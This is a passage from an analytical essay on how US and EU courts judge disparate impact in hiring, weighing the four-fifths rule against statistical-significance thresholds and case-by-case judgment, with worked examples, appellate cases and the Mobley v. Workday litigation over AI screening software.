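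A plaintiff who challenges hiring software may not need the exception, because she can name the model's final score as the practice. Courts do not usually make plaintiffs attack a written exam question by question. In *Isabel v. City of Memphis* (2005), for example, the Sixth Circuit considered the overall results of a police promotion exam and its pass mark. In *Jones*, which concerned the Boston police department's drug tests of officers' hair, the plaintiffs treated eight years of testing as a single practice. They later argued that the department had to defend more than a dozen versions of the test separately, but the First Circuit rejected this as inconsistent with their earlier position. A plaintiff could likewise treat a model that its vendor updates every month as a single practice, though an employer might dispute this, which the police department had not done.

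The exception would matter more if the employer insisted that the plaintiff identify which of the model's inputs caused the disparity. Suppose a model rejects anyone who lives more than 20 miles from the job and anyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history. Of 100 Black applicants, 30 have both features, and of 100 white applicants, 10 have both. The rest have neither. The model accepts 70% of the Black applicants and 90% of the white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.78. If the employer deletes either rule, the other still rejects the same 40 people. An analyst who tested one input at a time would conclude that neither caused the disparity, although together they cause all of it.

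Models with hundreds of overlapping inputs can have the same problem in a less clear-cut form, which would give a plaintiff a good argument for treating the model as one practice. An employer could reply that an engineer can remove any input or combination of inputs from a model and rerun it, which is impossible with a supervisor's decision. In the example, deleting both rules at once would reveal the cause. A court would have to decide whether "separation" means being able to remove an input or being able to determine how much of the disparity it causes. The plaintiff must show that separation is impossible, and she would probably need access to the model and its data to do so.

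Many employers also combine a score with human judgment. If the software rejects half the applicants before a recruiter sees the rest, the employer's records should show the effect of each stage, and the plaintiff would have to address each one separately. If the recruiter instead forms an overall impression from the score and the résumé together, the exception fits much better.

### Two standard deviations as a working rule

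Congress and the Supreme Court have not set a number, so most appeals judges have used one from statistics. According to the First Circuit in *Jones*, most federal courts have settled on a five percent threshold, which corresponds to about 1.96 standard deviations. The court cited decisions from six other circuits. The Seventh had called two standard deviations "normally enough", while the Tenth had kept the vaguer "two or three" from *Castaneda*. The First Circuit criticized that phrase because any number greater than two or three is also greater than two.

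The Third Circuit reached this threshold while quoting *Watson* in *Stagi v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (2010), an unpublished decision. The judges agreed that no "rigid mathematical formula" decides whether a plaintiff has a prima facie case, and that a disparity must be "sufficiently substantial" to raise an inference of causation. Citing a leading treatise for the point that plaintiffs usually meet this standard by showing that the disparity is very unlikely to have occurred at random, they concluded that a result of two to three standard deviations or more "will typically be sufficient". O'Connor's reference to an inference of causation supports this reasoning, but her word "substantial" fits it less well, because a very small difference can also be very unlikely to arise by chance.

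Two standard deviations has become a working rule, but not quite the formula that O'Connor said the Court had never adopted. The Third Circuit added that there was "no precise threshold" for every case. The First Circuit accepted 1.96 only because the police department had not challenged it, and declined to decide whether it applied generally. In these courts, a plaintiff who clears the threshold can usually expect to get past the first step unless the employer finds a fault in her data or method.

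Whether a disparity is statistically significant can depend on how it is measured. In *Stagi*, the passenger railroad Amtrak required union employees to spend a year in their current job before they could apply for a management post. Sharyn Stagi and Winifred Ladd had been managers until Amtrak cut their jobs in 2002. They returned to union positions, and the rule blocked them from applying for management vacancies, including some for jobs they had held or supervised. Their expert identified a pool of likely candidates for each of 716 vacancies, combined the pools, and found a disparity between men and women of 3.855 standard deviations. Amtrak's expert compared women with men inside each pool and added up the results. Across about 600 vacancies, he found only 6.2 more ineligible women than expected, which was not statistically significant. The Third Circuit called the case close and sent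 it back for further proceedings because Amtrak had not convincingly explained why combining the pools was wrong.

Judges also sometimes misread the threshold. The Third Circuit wrote that a probability level of 0.05 means there is only a 5% chance that the disparity is random. Tobia's *Yale Law Journal* survey of these cases, *Disparate Statistics* (2017), warns against this reading. The calculation assumes that the practice treats both groups alike and measures how often chance would then produce such a large difference, so it does not show how likely that assumption is to be true.

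### When the four-fifths rule finds no problem

The threshold matters most when the impact ratio is above 0.80, because the employer can then argue that its practice satisfies the four-fifths rule. *Isabel*, *Stagi* and *Jones* all involved ratios above 0.80. *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991) did too, but the Second Circuit decided it the other way. *Bew v. City of Chicago* (2001), a Seventh Circuit case that the trial judge in *Isabel* cited, also involved a ratio above 0.80.

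| Case | Practice | Impact ratio | Standard deviations | Enough for a prima facie case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Waisome*, Second Circuit | Written exam | 0.87 | 2.68 | No |
| *Bew*, Seventh Circuit | Exam | 0.98 | More than 5 | Yes |
| *Isabel*, Sixth Circuit | Police promotion exam | 0.83 | 2.35 | Yes |
| *Stagi*, Third Circuit | One-year rule | 0.97 | 3.86 | Yes, if combining the pools was sound |
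| *Jones*, First Circuit | Hair drug test | 0.99 | 7.14 | Yes |

Memphis had tried to satisfy the four-fifths rule. In 2000, 120 police sergeants took a written test for promotion to lieutenant, with a pass mark of 70 that the police union had insisted on. Black candidates passed at less than 45% of the white rate. The city's consultant then lowered the pass mark to 66 and gave everyone credit for nine faulty questions. After these changes, 51 of 57 white candidates (89.5%) and 47 of 63 Black candidates (74.6%) passed, which raised the impact ratio to 0.83.

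Four Black sergeants who had still failed sued, and won. The Sixth Circuit held that satisfying the four-fifths rule was no defense if other statistics showed an adverse impact. The judges said they preferred to look at "the sum of statistical evidence", and quoted the line from *Teamsters* about the variety of statistics, as O'Connor had. They also agreed with the trial judge that the pass mark had no business justification. The consultant had never validated it, and a candidate who scored exactly 66 ranked second overall once the city added the other parts of the assessment. The judges still cited *Wards Cove* for the employer's lighter burden of producing evidence, which Congress had replaced 14 years earlier, but they found that the city could not meet even that burden.

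Judge Alice Batchelder dissented. She wrote that employers had relied on the four-fifths rule as a bright line for 20 years, and that the majority had exposed them to lawsuits based on the "newest statistical flavor of the month" without explaining which tests to use. Although she was defending a numerical rule, she also quoted O'Connor's sentence in *Watson* about mathematical formulas, using its requirement that disparities be "sufficiently substantial" to argue for the employer. She thought the gap between 89.5% and 74.6% was too small in practical terms to meet that requirement.

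The statistical evidence in *Isabel* was also less secure than the result suggests. The figure of 2.35 standard deviations came from the plaintiffs' expert, according to the trial court's opinion in *Isabel v. City of Memphis* (W.D. Tenn.). The standard formula for comparing two groups gives about 2.1 on the pass counts above. If one more Black sergeant had passed, it would give 1.9, just under the usual threshold. One plaintiff, Gregory Sanders, missed the pass mark by one point.

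The Second Circuit had rejected the claim in *Waisome* partly because of this kind of fragility. As the Third Circuit described that case, the disparity would not have been statistically significant if two more of the 64 Black candidates had passed. The Second Circuit also thought a Black pass rate of 87% of the white rate was not low enough to matter. *Waisome* was close to *Isabel* on both measures, and judges who followed the Second Circuit's reasoning would probably have ruled for Memphis.

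### How small is too small

Boston's hair tests raised the question of size more sharply. From 1999 to 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine (1.3%), compared with 30 of 10,885 tests on white ones (just under 0.3%). The rates differed by one percentage point, but the Black rate was almost five times the white rate. The First Circuit found neither description helpful and relied instead on the difference of 7.14 standard deviations, which made chance an almost impossible explanation.

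That figure comes from the usual calculation, which assumes that the test results are independent. They were not fully independent, because many officers took the test every year. The department raised this objection too late and in too little detail for the court to consider it. But the disparity was also statistically significant in at least three individual years, and the objection is much weaker for single-year results.

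The department mainly argued that a disparity must also have practical significance, and that the four-fifths rule should measure it. About 98.7% of tests on Black officers and 99.7% of those on white officers were negative, so the impact ratio was 0.99. The First Circuit accepted that the Uniform Guidelines treat practical significance as relevant, and that very small disparities are unlikely to reveal hidden intent. It still rejected the requirement, mainly because it knew of no generally accepted test for practical significance. It thought a judge who called a disparity practically significant might mean only that it seemed big enough to sue over.

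The court also showed how badly the four-fifths rule could work for dismissals. If a department with 500 Black officers and 1,200 white officers fired 90 Black officers and nobody else under a new policy, 82% of the Black officers would keep their jobs, compared with 100% of the white officers. The ratio would be above 0.80, so there would be no adverse impact under the rule. If the rule were applied to dismissal rates instead, there would be adverse impact even if the department fired a single Black officer. The judges doubted that any single measure of size would work, because the kind of harm also matters. Losing some marks on one part of a promotion test is less serious than losing a job and getting a reputation as a drug user.

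This reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Watson*. O'Connor let judges decide case by case whether a disparity was substantial, while the First Circuit rejected practical significance partly because it would require judges to do that. The court preferred statistical significance, which has an accepted numerical threshold. It reasoned that other parts of the law would filter out trivial claims. Small disparities usually need large samples to reach statistical significance, the employer can prove business necessity, and a plaintiff who proposes an alternative practice must generally show with equal confidence that it would produce a smaller disparity.

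Automated hiring often involves large samples, however. If a company's software screens 50,000 men and 50,000 women and accepts 10% of the men and 9.6% of the women, the disparity is about 2.1 standard deviations. In the First and Third Circuits, the company could not defeat the prima facie case merely by arguing that a difference of 0.4 percentage points is trivial.

It might succeed in other parts of the country. Tobia cites a count by another legal scholar, Elliott Ko, in which the First, Third and Tenth Circuits oppose a test of practical significance at this stage, the Second, Fourth, Fifth, Sixth, Ninth and Eleventh endorse one, and the Seventh, Eighth and D.C. Circuits have no clear precedent. Tobia cautions that the split may be narrower than this, because judges who find no "practical significance" sometimes mean that the disparity is too small to matter and sometimes that the evidence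 is too weak to show a real disparity. The concern in *Waisome* about two extra passes relates to the strength of the evidence. In *Frazier v. Garrison I.S.D.* (1993), a clearer example of a ruling on size, the Fifth Circuit dismissed a gap of 4.5 percentage points because it had earlier found 7.1 points insufficient.

The count also places *Isabel* among the decisions that endorse practical significance, although the majority made no finding on it and only the dissent relied on it. In *Stagi*, the Third Circuit said it could find no appeals court that required practical significance. Some of this disagreement disappears if we separate courts that consider the size of a disparity from courts that require a minimum size in every case. *Jones* and *Frazier* still conflict, because in *Jones* the First Circuit allowed a claim over a gap of one percentage point.

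Scholars disagree about which approach is better. Stenger (2015) argues for requiring practical significance in *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston*. Tobia defends the First Circuit because he reads *Griggs* as meant to remove every unnecessary barrier, however small its effect. He would have courts consider the size of the effect at the business necessity stage, where the employer must show that the practice is useful enough to justify the harm.

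The Boston officers' case gives some support to each side. They sued in 2005, and in 2012 the trial judge rejected their Title VII claim for lack of practical significance. The First Circuit disagreed. On a second appeal, in December 2016, it held that the hair test was job related, but that a factfinder could still conclude that another method would have met the department's needs with less effect on Black officers, as the legal news service Mealey's (2017) reported. If the First Circuit had agreed with the trial judge, the city would have avoided further litigation over the claim, including the second appeal. But people who may well have had a real grievance would have lost their Title VII case. In a separate proceeding in 2013, the state's Civil Service Commission ordered the department to reinstate five of the plaintiffs with partial back pay.

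A large disparity does not guarantee that the plaintiff will win. Catherine Erdman, an experienced firefighter from another Wisconsin city, failed the physical test for Madison's fire department in 2014. HRMorning, a trade publication, reported that 28 of the 499 applicants who took the test were women and that only four of the women passed. According to Justia's summary of *Erdman v. City of Madison* (2024), she proposed a test licensed by the firefighters' union as a less discriminatory alternative. The Seventh Circuit accepted that she had made a prima facie case but ruled for the city because the test was job related and served the city's legitimate needs, as Mealey's reported in *7th Circuit Upholds Firefighter Test Despite Disparate Impact On Women* (2024).

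## The view that each disparity must be judged in its context

Madison kept a physical test that most women failed, while Boston had to justify a drug test on which Black and white officers' results differed by one percentage point. Because an employer may be able to justify a large disparity but not a small one, supporters of case-by-case judgment see nothing strange in these outcomes, which seem backwards to someone who wants a threshold. Supporters of this view accept that courts need statistics, but deny that comparing a statistic with a threshold is enough to find discrimination.

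### What a ratio leaves out

In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) make this argument to computer scientists. They start from the three steps of a disparate impact case. An impact ratio measures only the disparity, which is part of the first step, so no ratio, however high or low, establishes whether an employer broke the law.

Suppose two companies give applicants the same typing test, and at each company the men's pass rate is 60% of the women's. One company hires court reporters and the other hires forklift drivers. Both have an impact ratio of 0.60, but only the first could easily defend the test. The ratio also doesn't show whether the employer could have used a method with a smaller disparity. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, point out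 that several models can predict almost equally well while producing different disparities. An employer's ratio of 0.60 would look much worse if another model predicted equally well with a ratio of 0.90.

Watkins and colleagues trace the confusion to a 2015 paper by Feldman and colleagues, who defined a data set as having "disparate impact" when:

Pr(favorable outcome | minority group) ÷ Pr(favorable outcome | majority group) ≤ 0.8

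Computer scientists came to use the phrase for this number, while lawyers use it for a body of law or for a court's finding. Watkins and colleagues set out the changes that turn the federal rule into the definition:

- The federal agencies generally regard a low ratio as evidence. The definition drops the agencies and makes a low ratio conclusive.
- The federal rule covers selection for jobs. The definition covers any favorable decision, such as a loan.
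- The federal rule applies to every racial or ethnic group. The definition allows only two groups.
- The federal rule divides by the rate of the group with the highest rate. The definition divides by the majority's rate.

Changing the denominator can reverse a result. Suppose most of an employer's applicants are white, and it accepts 30% of white applicants, 45% of Asian applicants and 27% of Black applicants. Under the federal rule, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 27 ÷ 45, or 0.60. Under the definition, it is 27 ÷ 30, or 0.90, and the employer passes.

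The 80% figure also spread through software for testing models. Watkins and colleagues found that six of the seven products they looked at in February 2022 suggested it as a threshold. In the documentation for its Audit-AI toolkit, the hiring-test company pymetrics called a ratio above 0.80 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". The developers of another toolkit, Aequitas, applied the same cut-off to false positive rates, which the federal rule does not cover. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, so at least one data scientist took the 80% figure from IBM's toolkit instead.

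Watkins and colleagues go too far when they call the ratio "irrelevant" to a court's finding. The Second Circuit, for example, considered it in *Waisome*. But their main conclusion does not depend on this point, because a judge who considers the ratio still has to decide the rest of the case.

### Choosing whom to compare

Measuring the disparity takes judgment too. A selection rate needs a denominator, but the law does not specify a single correct one, and reasonable choices can give very different results. Someone therefore has to decide whom to include in the comparison before a threshold can be useful. Watkins and colleagues give the example of women applying to be firefighters in Brooklyn, whom an analyst might compare with the population of the borough or of all New York City. *Hazelwood* involved a similar dispute over whether to count St. Louis teachers.

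Even when software records every application, a court must still decide which applicants to compare. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 120 of the men and 40 of the women hold a certain license. The software forwards 48 men and 15 women to a recruiter, all of them licensed. Among all applicants, the selection rates are 24% for men and 15% for women, an impact ratio of 0.63. Among license holders, the rates are 40% and 37.5%, a ratio of 0.94. The employer would want to count only the license holders. That is fair if the job requires the license, but the employer would have to prove that it does as part of showing business necessity. A judge who counted only license holders without requiring that proof would be accepting much of the employer's defense before hearing it.

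The European Union forbids indirect discrimination, its closest equivalent to disparate impact. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) reviewed the EU rules and the decisions of the European Court of Justice and national courts, and found no fixed threshold for an unlawful disparity. The acceptable level of disparity depends on the kind of harm, whether it falls on a minority, and the history of injustice in the country concerned. Judges also choose the comparison group case by case. They have had to decide whether part-time workers are comparable to full-time workers, and whether clinical therapists do work equal to that of pharmacists.

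The European Court of Justice has tied the comparison group to the scope of the challenged rule. Wachter and colleagues doubt that this will help much with large platforms. If Amazon advertises a job online, the group might include people all over the world, everyone who applied, or only the applicants with the minimum qualifications.

Whether a court finds discrimination can depend on how it defines the group, as it did in the case of David Parris. His pension scheme would provide for a surviving civil partner only if the couple had formed the partnership before he turned 60. He had been in his relationship for 30 years, but civil partnerships did not become legal until after he turned 60. The Court considered age and sexual orientation separately and held that the two together could not amount to discrimination if neither did so alone. Scholars have criticized the decision. While it stands,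 an analyst could compare older gay men with everyone else and find a large disparity that the Court would not recognize as discrimination.

Wachter and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate a test for discrimination under EU law, because the law leaves political and moral choices to judges. They call this approach "contextual equality" and regard its flexibility as an advantage. Part of their reasoning doesn't apply to the United States, because Title VII is a single statute, whereas the EU sets general rules that each member state writes into its own law. They also report that European courts rarely use statistics and have applied contradictory tests when they do, which leaves people with different protection in different countries. The EU experience is therefore good evidence that a legal system can operate without a threshold, but much weaker evidence that this works well.

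Judges' reasoning is not always easier to inspect than a formula. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) compares fairness metrics with the reasoning of the Court of Justice and concludes that both often rest on unstated moral assumptions.

### Whether the job justifies the practice

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst focus on the employer's defense in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), a law review article that computer scientists often cite. To train a model that predicts success in a job, someone has to define success and find past examples of it. The definition differs from job to job, and the examples may reflect earlier discrimination. Whether the predictions justify the disparity therefore depends on facts about the job and the data that the ratio does not include.

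Suppose a company trains a model to predict who will stay for at least two years. If women used to leave early because managers treated them badly, the model may give women lower scores and still be quite accurate. A judge would have to ask whether staying two years matters for this job and whether the old pattern would continue under better managers.

Barocas and Selbst offer only qualified support for case-by-case judgment, because they doubted that judges would question employers' justifications. Developers build hiring models to find correlations with job performance, and a correlation may be enough to establish business necessity. Barocas and Selbst feared that courts would therefore approve models that reproduce old patterns of exclusion. A judge who considers the context can catch a bad justification, but only by examining it closely.

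Regulators have sometimes examined employment tests closely. Burrows recalls that in 2021 the EEOC obtained relief for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done the same work successfully. In a housing case that Chien and colleagues describe, renters challenged a screening score that SafeRent Solutions based partly on credit history. Poor credit may be a reason to worry about unpaid rent, but some of these applicants had government vouchers that guaranteed the landlord a monthly payment. The case ended in 2024 with a $2.28 million settlement and an agreement to change the scoring for voucher holders.

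### Two recent misstatements of the law

Most appeals courts give more weight to statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule, but technical papers still describe the rule in ways the case law does not support. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, calls it the "dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States".

Barach's paper presents a method for finding individual decisions that sex, race or age may have changed. Barach describes a high bias score as "a signal, not a verdict" and does not claim to automate a court's decision. The misstatement matters more in the experiment, where Barach calls an impact ratio of 0.80 "legal parity". Barach trained a model on US census records, treating an income above $50,000 as if it were a decision to advance a job applicant. The impact ratio for women was 0.078, and reversing every decision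 that the protected traits had changed raised it only to 0.449. Barach attributes the remaining gap to "merit" features, such as education and hours worked, that correlate with protected traits.

In a real case, much of the argument would be about those features. Duke Power's diploma requirement also measured education, and the company lost because it could not connect the diploma to the work. The census records cover people in thousands of different jobs, so there is no single job for which to judge whether education was a fair requirement. Neither a ratio of 0.80 nor one of 0.449 would have settled whether the model was lawful.

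Chien and colleagues make a different mistake. They warn that machine-learning researchers overemphasize the four-fifths rule, citing a later version of the paper by Watkins, yet in the same paragraph they write that the Supreme Court endorsed the rule in *Griggs*. The Court decided *Griggs* in 1971, seven years before the federal agencies adopted the rule. The error may come from the Court's statement in *Griggs* that the EEOC's testing guidelines deserved great deference, but those guidelines did not yet contain the four-fifths rule. Chien and colleagues also write that courts generally require practical as well as statistical significance, although the First and Third Circuits have rejected that requirement.

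Two papers are too few to show how common such errors are, but it is telling that one of the errors appears in a paper meant to bring researchers closer to legal practice.

### Who answers for the software in *Mobley v. Workday*

The most prominent American case about hiring software is in its fourth year, and no court has ruled on whether the software discriminates. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. Some rejections came within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays reporting by Reuters. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs argue could have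 indicated his race. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools evaluate qualifications.

Workday sells software and was not an employer Mobley wanted to work for, so the court first had to decide whether he could sue it. Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* explains that the court dismissed his complaint in January 2024, with permission to try again, because he had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an "employment agency". Mobley then argued that Workday was an agent of the employers. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case continue on that theory in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* of July 12, 2024.

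Lin began with the federal statutes, which define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer. According to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, she also relied on an appeals court decision that an agent can be liable when an employer delegates functions that employers traditionally perform. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated the rejection of applicants to its software. Lin dismissed his intentional discrimination claims but kept his disparate impact claims, as Labor and Employment Law Insights reported.

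Lin distinguished Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not responsible, because its program takes no part in the decision. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, notes that Lin used the same distinction when she later defined which applicants could join the case, excluding anyone whom an employer screened out using only its own criteria. Whether that exclusion applies to a particular applicant depends on which features the employer switched on and what they did, and a threshold would not help decide that.

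In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which governs that claim, employers can defend themselves by showing that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than showing business necessity. Workday objected that the applicants had different qualifications and had applied to different employers. Lin answered in the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that the applicants shared one central question, whether Workday's AI recommendation system had a disparate impact on people over 40. The plaintiffs will have to prove a "significant disparate impact", but Lin gave no figure for "significant".

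The 2026 rulings mostly settled the scope of the case and what evidence the plaintiffs could get. In March Lin ruled on a request to dismiss parts of the latest complaint. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, read the order as changing very little. In June the court kept claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

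The decisions on evidence may matter more. Strydom reports that in May the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it. In July the court found that Workday did not possess the data either, even though it sits on Workday's servers, because contracts bar the company from freely opening its customers' accounts. Workday had also tested Candidate Skills Match for bias. This tool compares an application with a job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. The court held that the tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.

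### What anyone has measured so far

When the plaintiffs asked to notify other applicants over 40, they relied on the complaint and on declarations from four people who had applied for hundreds of jobs and received almost nothing but rejections. This evidence was enough at that stage, where the standard is "loosely akin to a plausibility standard", but it did not measure how any group fared.

Figures for the whole platform don't supply the missing information. According to testimony that the plaintiffs cite, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024, and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 for every 100 applications. Someone who sent 100 applications, each with an independent 7.6% chance of success, would have about one chance in 2,700 of getting no offers. Mobley's record looks suspicious by that standard, but he presumably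 sent much the same résumé each time, so his chances were not independent. Competition also differs greatly between jobs. The totals include employers that never switched on the disputed features, and aren't broken down by race, age or disability.

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined by then. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contained no ages. If so, the expert has not yet measured a disparity for the claim with the most participants.

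Workday also says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most applications fail everywhere, and people who join a lawsuit over rejections will have plenty from both kinds of employer. A useful comparison would cover all applicants and test whether the gap in outcomes between older and younger ones was wider at employers that had enabled the feature.

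Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on March 9, 2027. They are awkward for supporters of case-by-case judgment because Workday is using context as a defense. It argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so the court could judge Workday's role only one job at a time. If Lin agrees, thousands of people would have to sue separately over jobs they probably would not have got anyway, and few would do so. Her May 2025 order suggests that the court could instead examine the software's effect once for everybody and leave differences between employers for later, but that requires data on applicants at many companies.

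### Slow, costly and unpredictable

Critics of judgment after the fact can fairly cite *Mobley*. The hearing on class certification, which will decide whether the plaintiffs may sue as a group, will take place four years after Mobley filed his complaint. The plaintiffs' request for certification was due in January 2026, but a week before the deadline they asked for six more months. They said late or incomplete documents from Workday had postponed "virtually all depositions", according to the court's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026). Meanwhile, employers have kept using the software without knowing whether it is lawful.

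Many disputes never get this far. Wachter and colleagues note that people harmed by an algorithm may never know it, whereas an insulting remark or an obviously unfair rule gives them a reason to complain. Chien and colleagues found 15 legal actions over algorithmic discrimination in the United States, in fields from hiring to insurance, but do not claim their list is complete. Several ended in settlements, which give other companies little guidance on how large a disparity is too large.

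Supporters of case-by-case judgment can reply that a threshold would not have prevented most of the delay in *Mobley*, because the parties have fought over whether a vendor can be liable, who may join the case and who holds the data. Even under a fixed rule of 0.80, the plaintiffs would need each applicant's age and result. Better records would help more than a threshold. Federal law requires mortgage lenders to report data on their loans, and Chien and colleagues describe how applicants who sued Navy Federal Credit Union for racial discrimination in 2023 could cite research based on those reports. A similar duty for hiring software would give judges evidence and leave them free to decide what it shows.

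Wachter and colleagues propose to standardize the statistical evidence but leave the verdict to judges. Their measure, conditional demographic disparity, compares a group's share of rejected applicants with its share of accepted applicants, within categories such as the type of job. In the earlier example, women were 24% of the applicants the software forwarded and 36% of those it rejected. Among license holders, they were 24% of those forwarded and 26% of those rejected, so most of the gap disappears. A judge would see both comparisons and still have to decide whether the license was a legitimate requirement.

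Burrows makes a different argument for liability, that it gives employers and developers a reason to check their tools before anyone sues. An employer can prepare its defense in advance by finding out whether the software measures what the job requires. The incentive is weaker if plaintiffs can't get the data they need to bring a credible case. Strydom warns that Workday's customers cannot count on its privileged bias tests to defend their decisions, so they would have to pay for tests of their own.

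The complaint about unpredictability is harder to answer. *Waisome* and *Isabel* involved similar figures, but the employer won one case and lost the other. A threshold of two standard deviations gives lawyers a rough guide to the first step of a case, but a developer choosing between two models cannot wait for a judge to consider the rest. Wachter and colleagues concede that flexibility can turn into "runaway subjectivity" if developers can pick whichever fairness metric makes their system look best. The standard measure they propose would limit that freedom, but it has no threshold, so a developer who calculates it still has to decide whether the result is acceptable.

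## The view that law and software need a fixed number

Before a company releases a résumé-scoring model, it may run a program that checks the model on past applicants. If the impact ratio is 0.83, the program needs a numerical threshold to compare it with and can't use a phrase like "sufficiently substantial". If the law supplies no number, an engineer has to choose one, and applicants will probably never learn what it was. People who favor thresholds would rather have a legislature or an agency choose it in public.

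### The case for a threshold

An employer that knows the threshold can test a selection method before using it. Memphis tried to do this in *Isabel* but lost, and Judge Batchelder, in dissent, objected largely to the lack of fair warning. A threshold would also help applicants, because their lawyers could tell in advance whether a disparity was large enough to sue over.

A threshold would also treat similar employers alike. Now, the same software with the same small disparity could lead to a prima facie case in Boston but probably not in Dallas, because the First and Fifth Circuits disagree about whether the size of a disparity matters.

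A fixed threshold also reduces the work of checking. Suppose a vendor's customers have 20,000 open jobs. A program could calculate a ratio for every job overnight, and the vendor's staff could look into those that missed the threshold. No court or agency could review all 20,000 individually. A threshold of about two standard deviations would flag roughly 1,000 jobs even if the software treated every group alike, because chance alone produces a difference that large about 5% of the time. Those false alarms are tolerable if a flag only leads to a closer look, but not if it leads to a fine.

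These arguments all support some number that everyone knows in advance. They do not show which number it should be, or that the number that starts an inquiry should also decide a lawsuit.

### One test for every court

Legal scholars have tried to supply a fixed number. Elaine Shoben's *Differential Pass-Fail Rates in Employment Testing* (1978), one of the two articles O'Connor cited against the four-fifths rule, criticized the rule for ignoring how many people took the test. Shoben proposed that courts use a standard statistical test of the difference between two pass rates. This kind of calculation gave 2.5 standard deviations in the earlier example of 200 white and 100 Black applicants. Jennifer Peresie argued in *Toward a Coherent Test for Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2009) that courts needed a single standard because the four-fifths rule and tests of statistical significance gave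 conflicting results.

A single standard could take several forms. Courts could require only a gap of two standard deviations, or they could also require an impact ratio below 0.80. In all five appeals court cases from *Waisome* to *Jones*, the plaintiffs' figures gave a gap of more than two standard deviations and a ratio above 0.80. All five groups would therefore get past the opening step under the first rule, including the plaintiffs who lost in *Waisome*. They would all fail if courts also required the lower ratio, even the Boston officers, whose disparity chance could hardly explain.

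Either rule would end the inconsistency between *Waisome* and *Isabel*. But choosing between the rules requires deciding how much a small but real disparity matters, and courts already disagree about that. Neither rule would settle how to group the data, which the two experts in *Stagi* disagreed about.

### What an algorithm lets investigators measure

A supervisor at Clara Watson's bank testified that "fifty or a hundred things" might enter into a decision, and nobody could rerun that decision with one of them removed. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2018) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that an algorithm can be easier to investigate than a person, as long as the law makes its owner keep the right records.

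They distinguish the program that scores applicants from the procedure that produced it. People design that procedure by choosing the outcome the model will predict, the information it may use and how it learns from past cases. An investigator with access to the data can examine each choice separately.

Suppose a model trained on managers' ratings selects 30% of men and 20% of women for a sales job. The investigator retrains it to predict actual sales, and it selects 30% of men and 27% of women. Most of the gap came from the decision to predict ratings. The investigator can test the choice of inputs in the same way. Any gap that remains may reflect disadvantages that applicants faced before they applied.

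Retraining can also show the employer and the court how much accuracy, if any, the model would lose if the disparity were reduced. If the second model predicts performance just as well, the employer has little reason to keep the first.

Kleinberg and colleagues thus remove one excuse for relying on impressions, but they do not need a threshold to do it. Their investigator can report that a change would raise the ratio from 0.67 to 0.90 without knowing what ratio the law should demand. Their argument also depends heavily on access to the records. In *Mobley*, the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, so the plaintiffs could not run this kind of test across the platform.

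### From the 80 percent rule to a test of the data

In *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, Feldman and colleagues (2015) went further and defined disparate impact mathematically, as a minority selection rate of no more than 0.8 times the majority's. Watkins and colleagues later criticized this definition. Feldman and colleagues also had a more ambitious aim, which was to determine whether a data set could lead to such a disparity before anyone used it to select people.

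Their test asks how well a computer can guess each person's group from the other information in the data. If nothing on a résumé gives any clue to race, a model that sees only the résumé can't select one race at a higher rate, except by chance. They measure the quality of the guesses by the balanced error rate:

balanced error = ½ × (share of minority applicants guessed to be majority + share of majority applicants guessed to be minority)

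Random guessing gives a balanced error of one half, and perfect guessing gives zero.

The link to the 80 percent rule takes a few steps. Let β be the minority's selection rate and α the majority's. Now use the hiring decision itself as a guess: assume that everyone selected belongs to the majority and everyone rejected belongs to the minority. The guess is wrong for a share β of the minority and for a share 1 − α of the majority, so:

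balanced error = (1 + β − α) ÷ 2

If β is at most 0.8 times α, then α is at least 1.25 times β. Substituting this gives:

balanced error ≤ ½ − β/8

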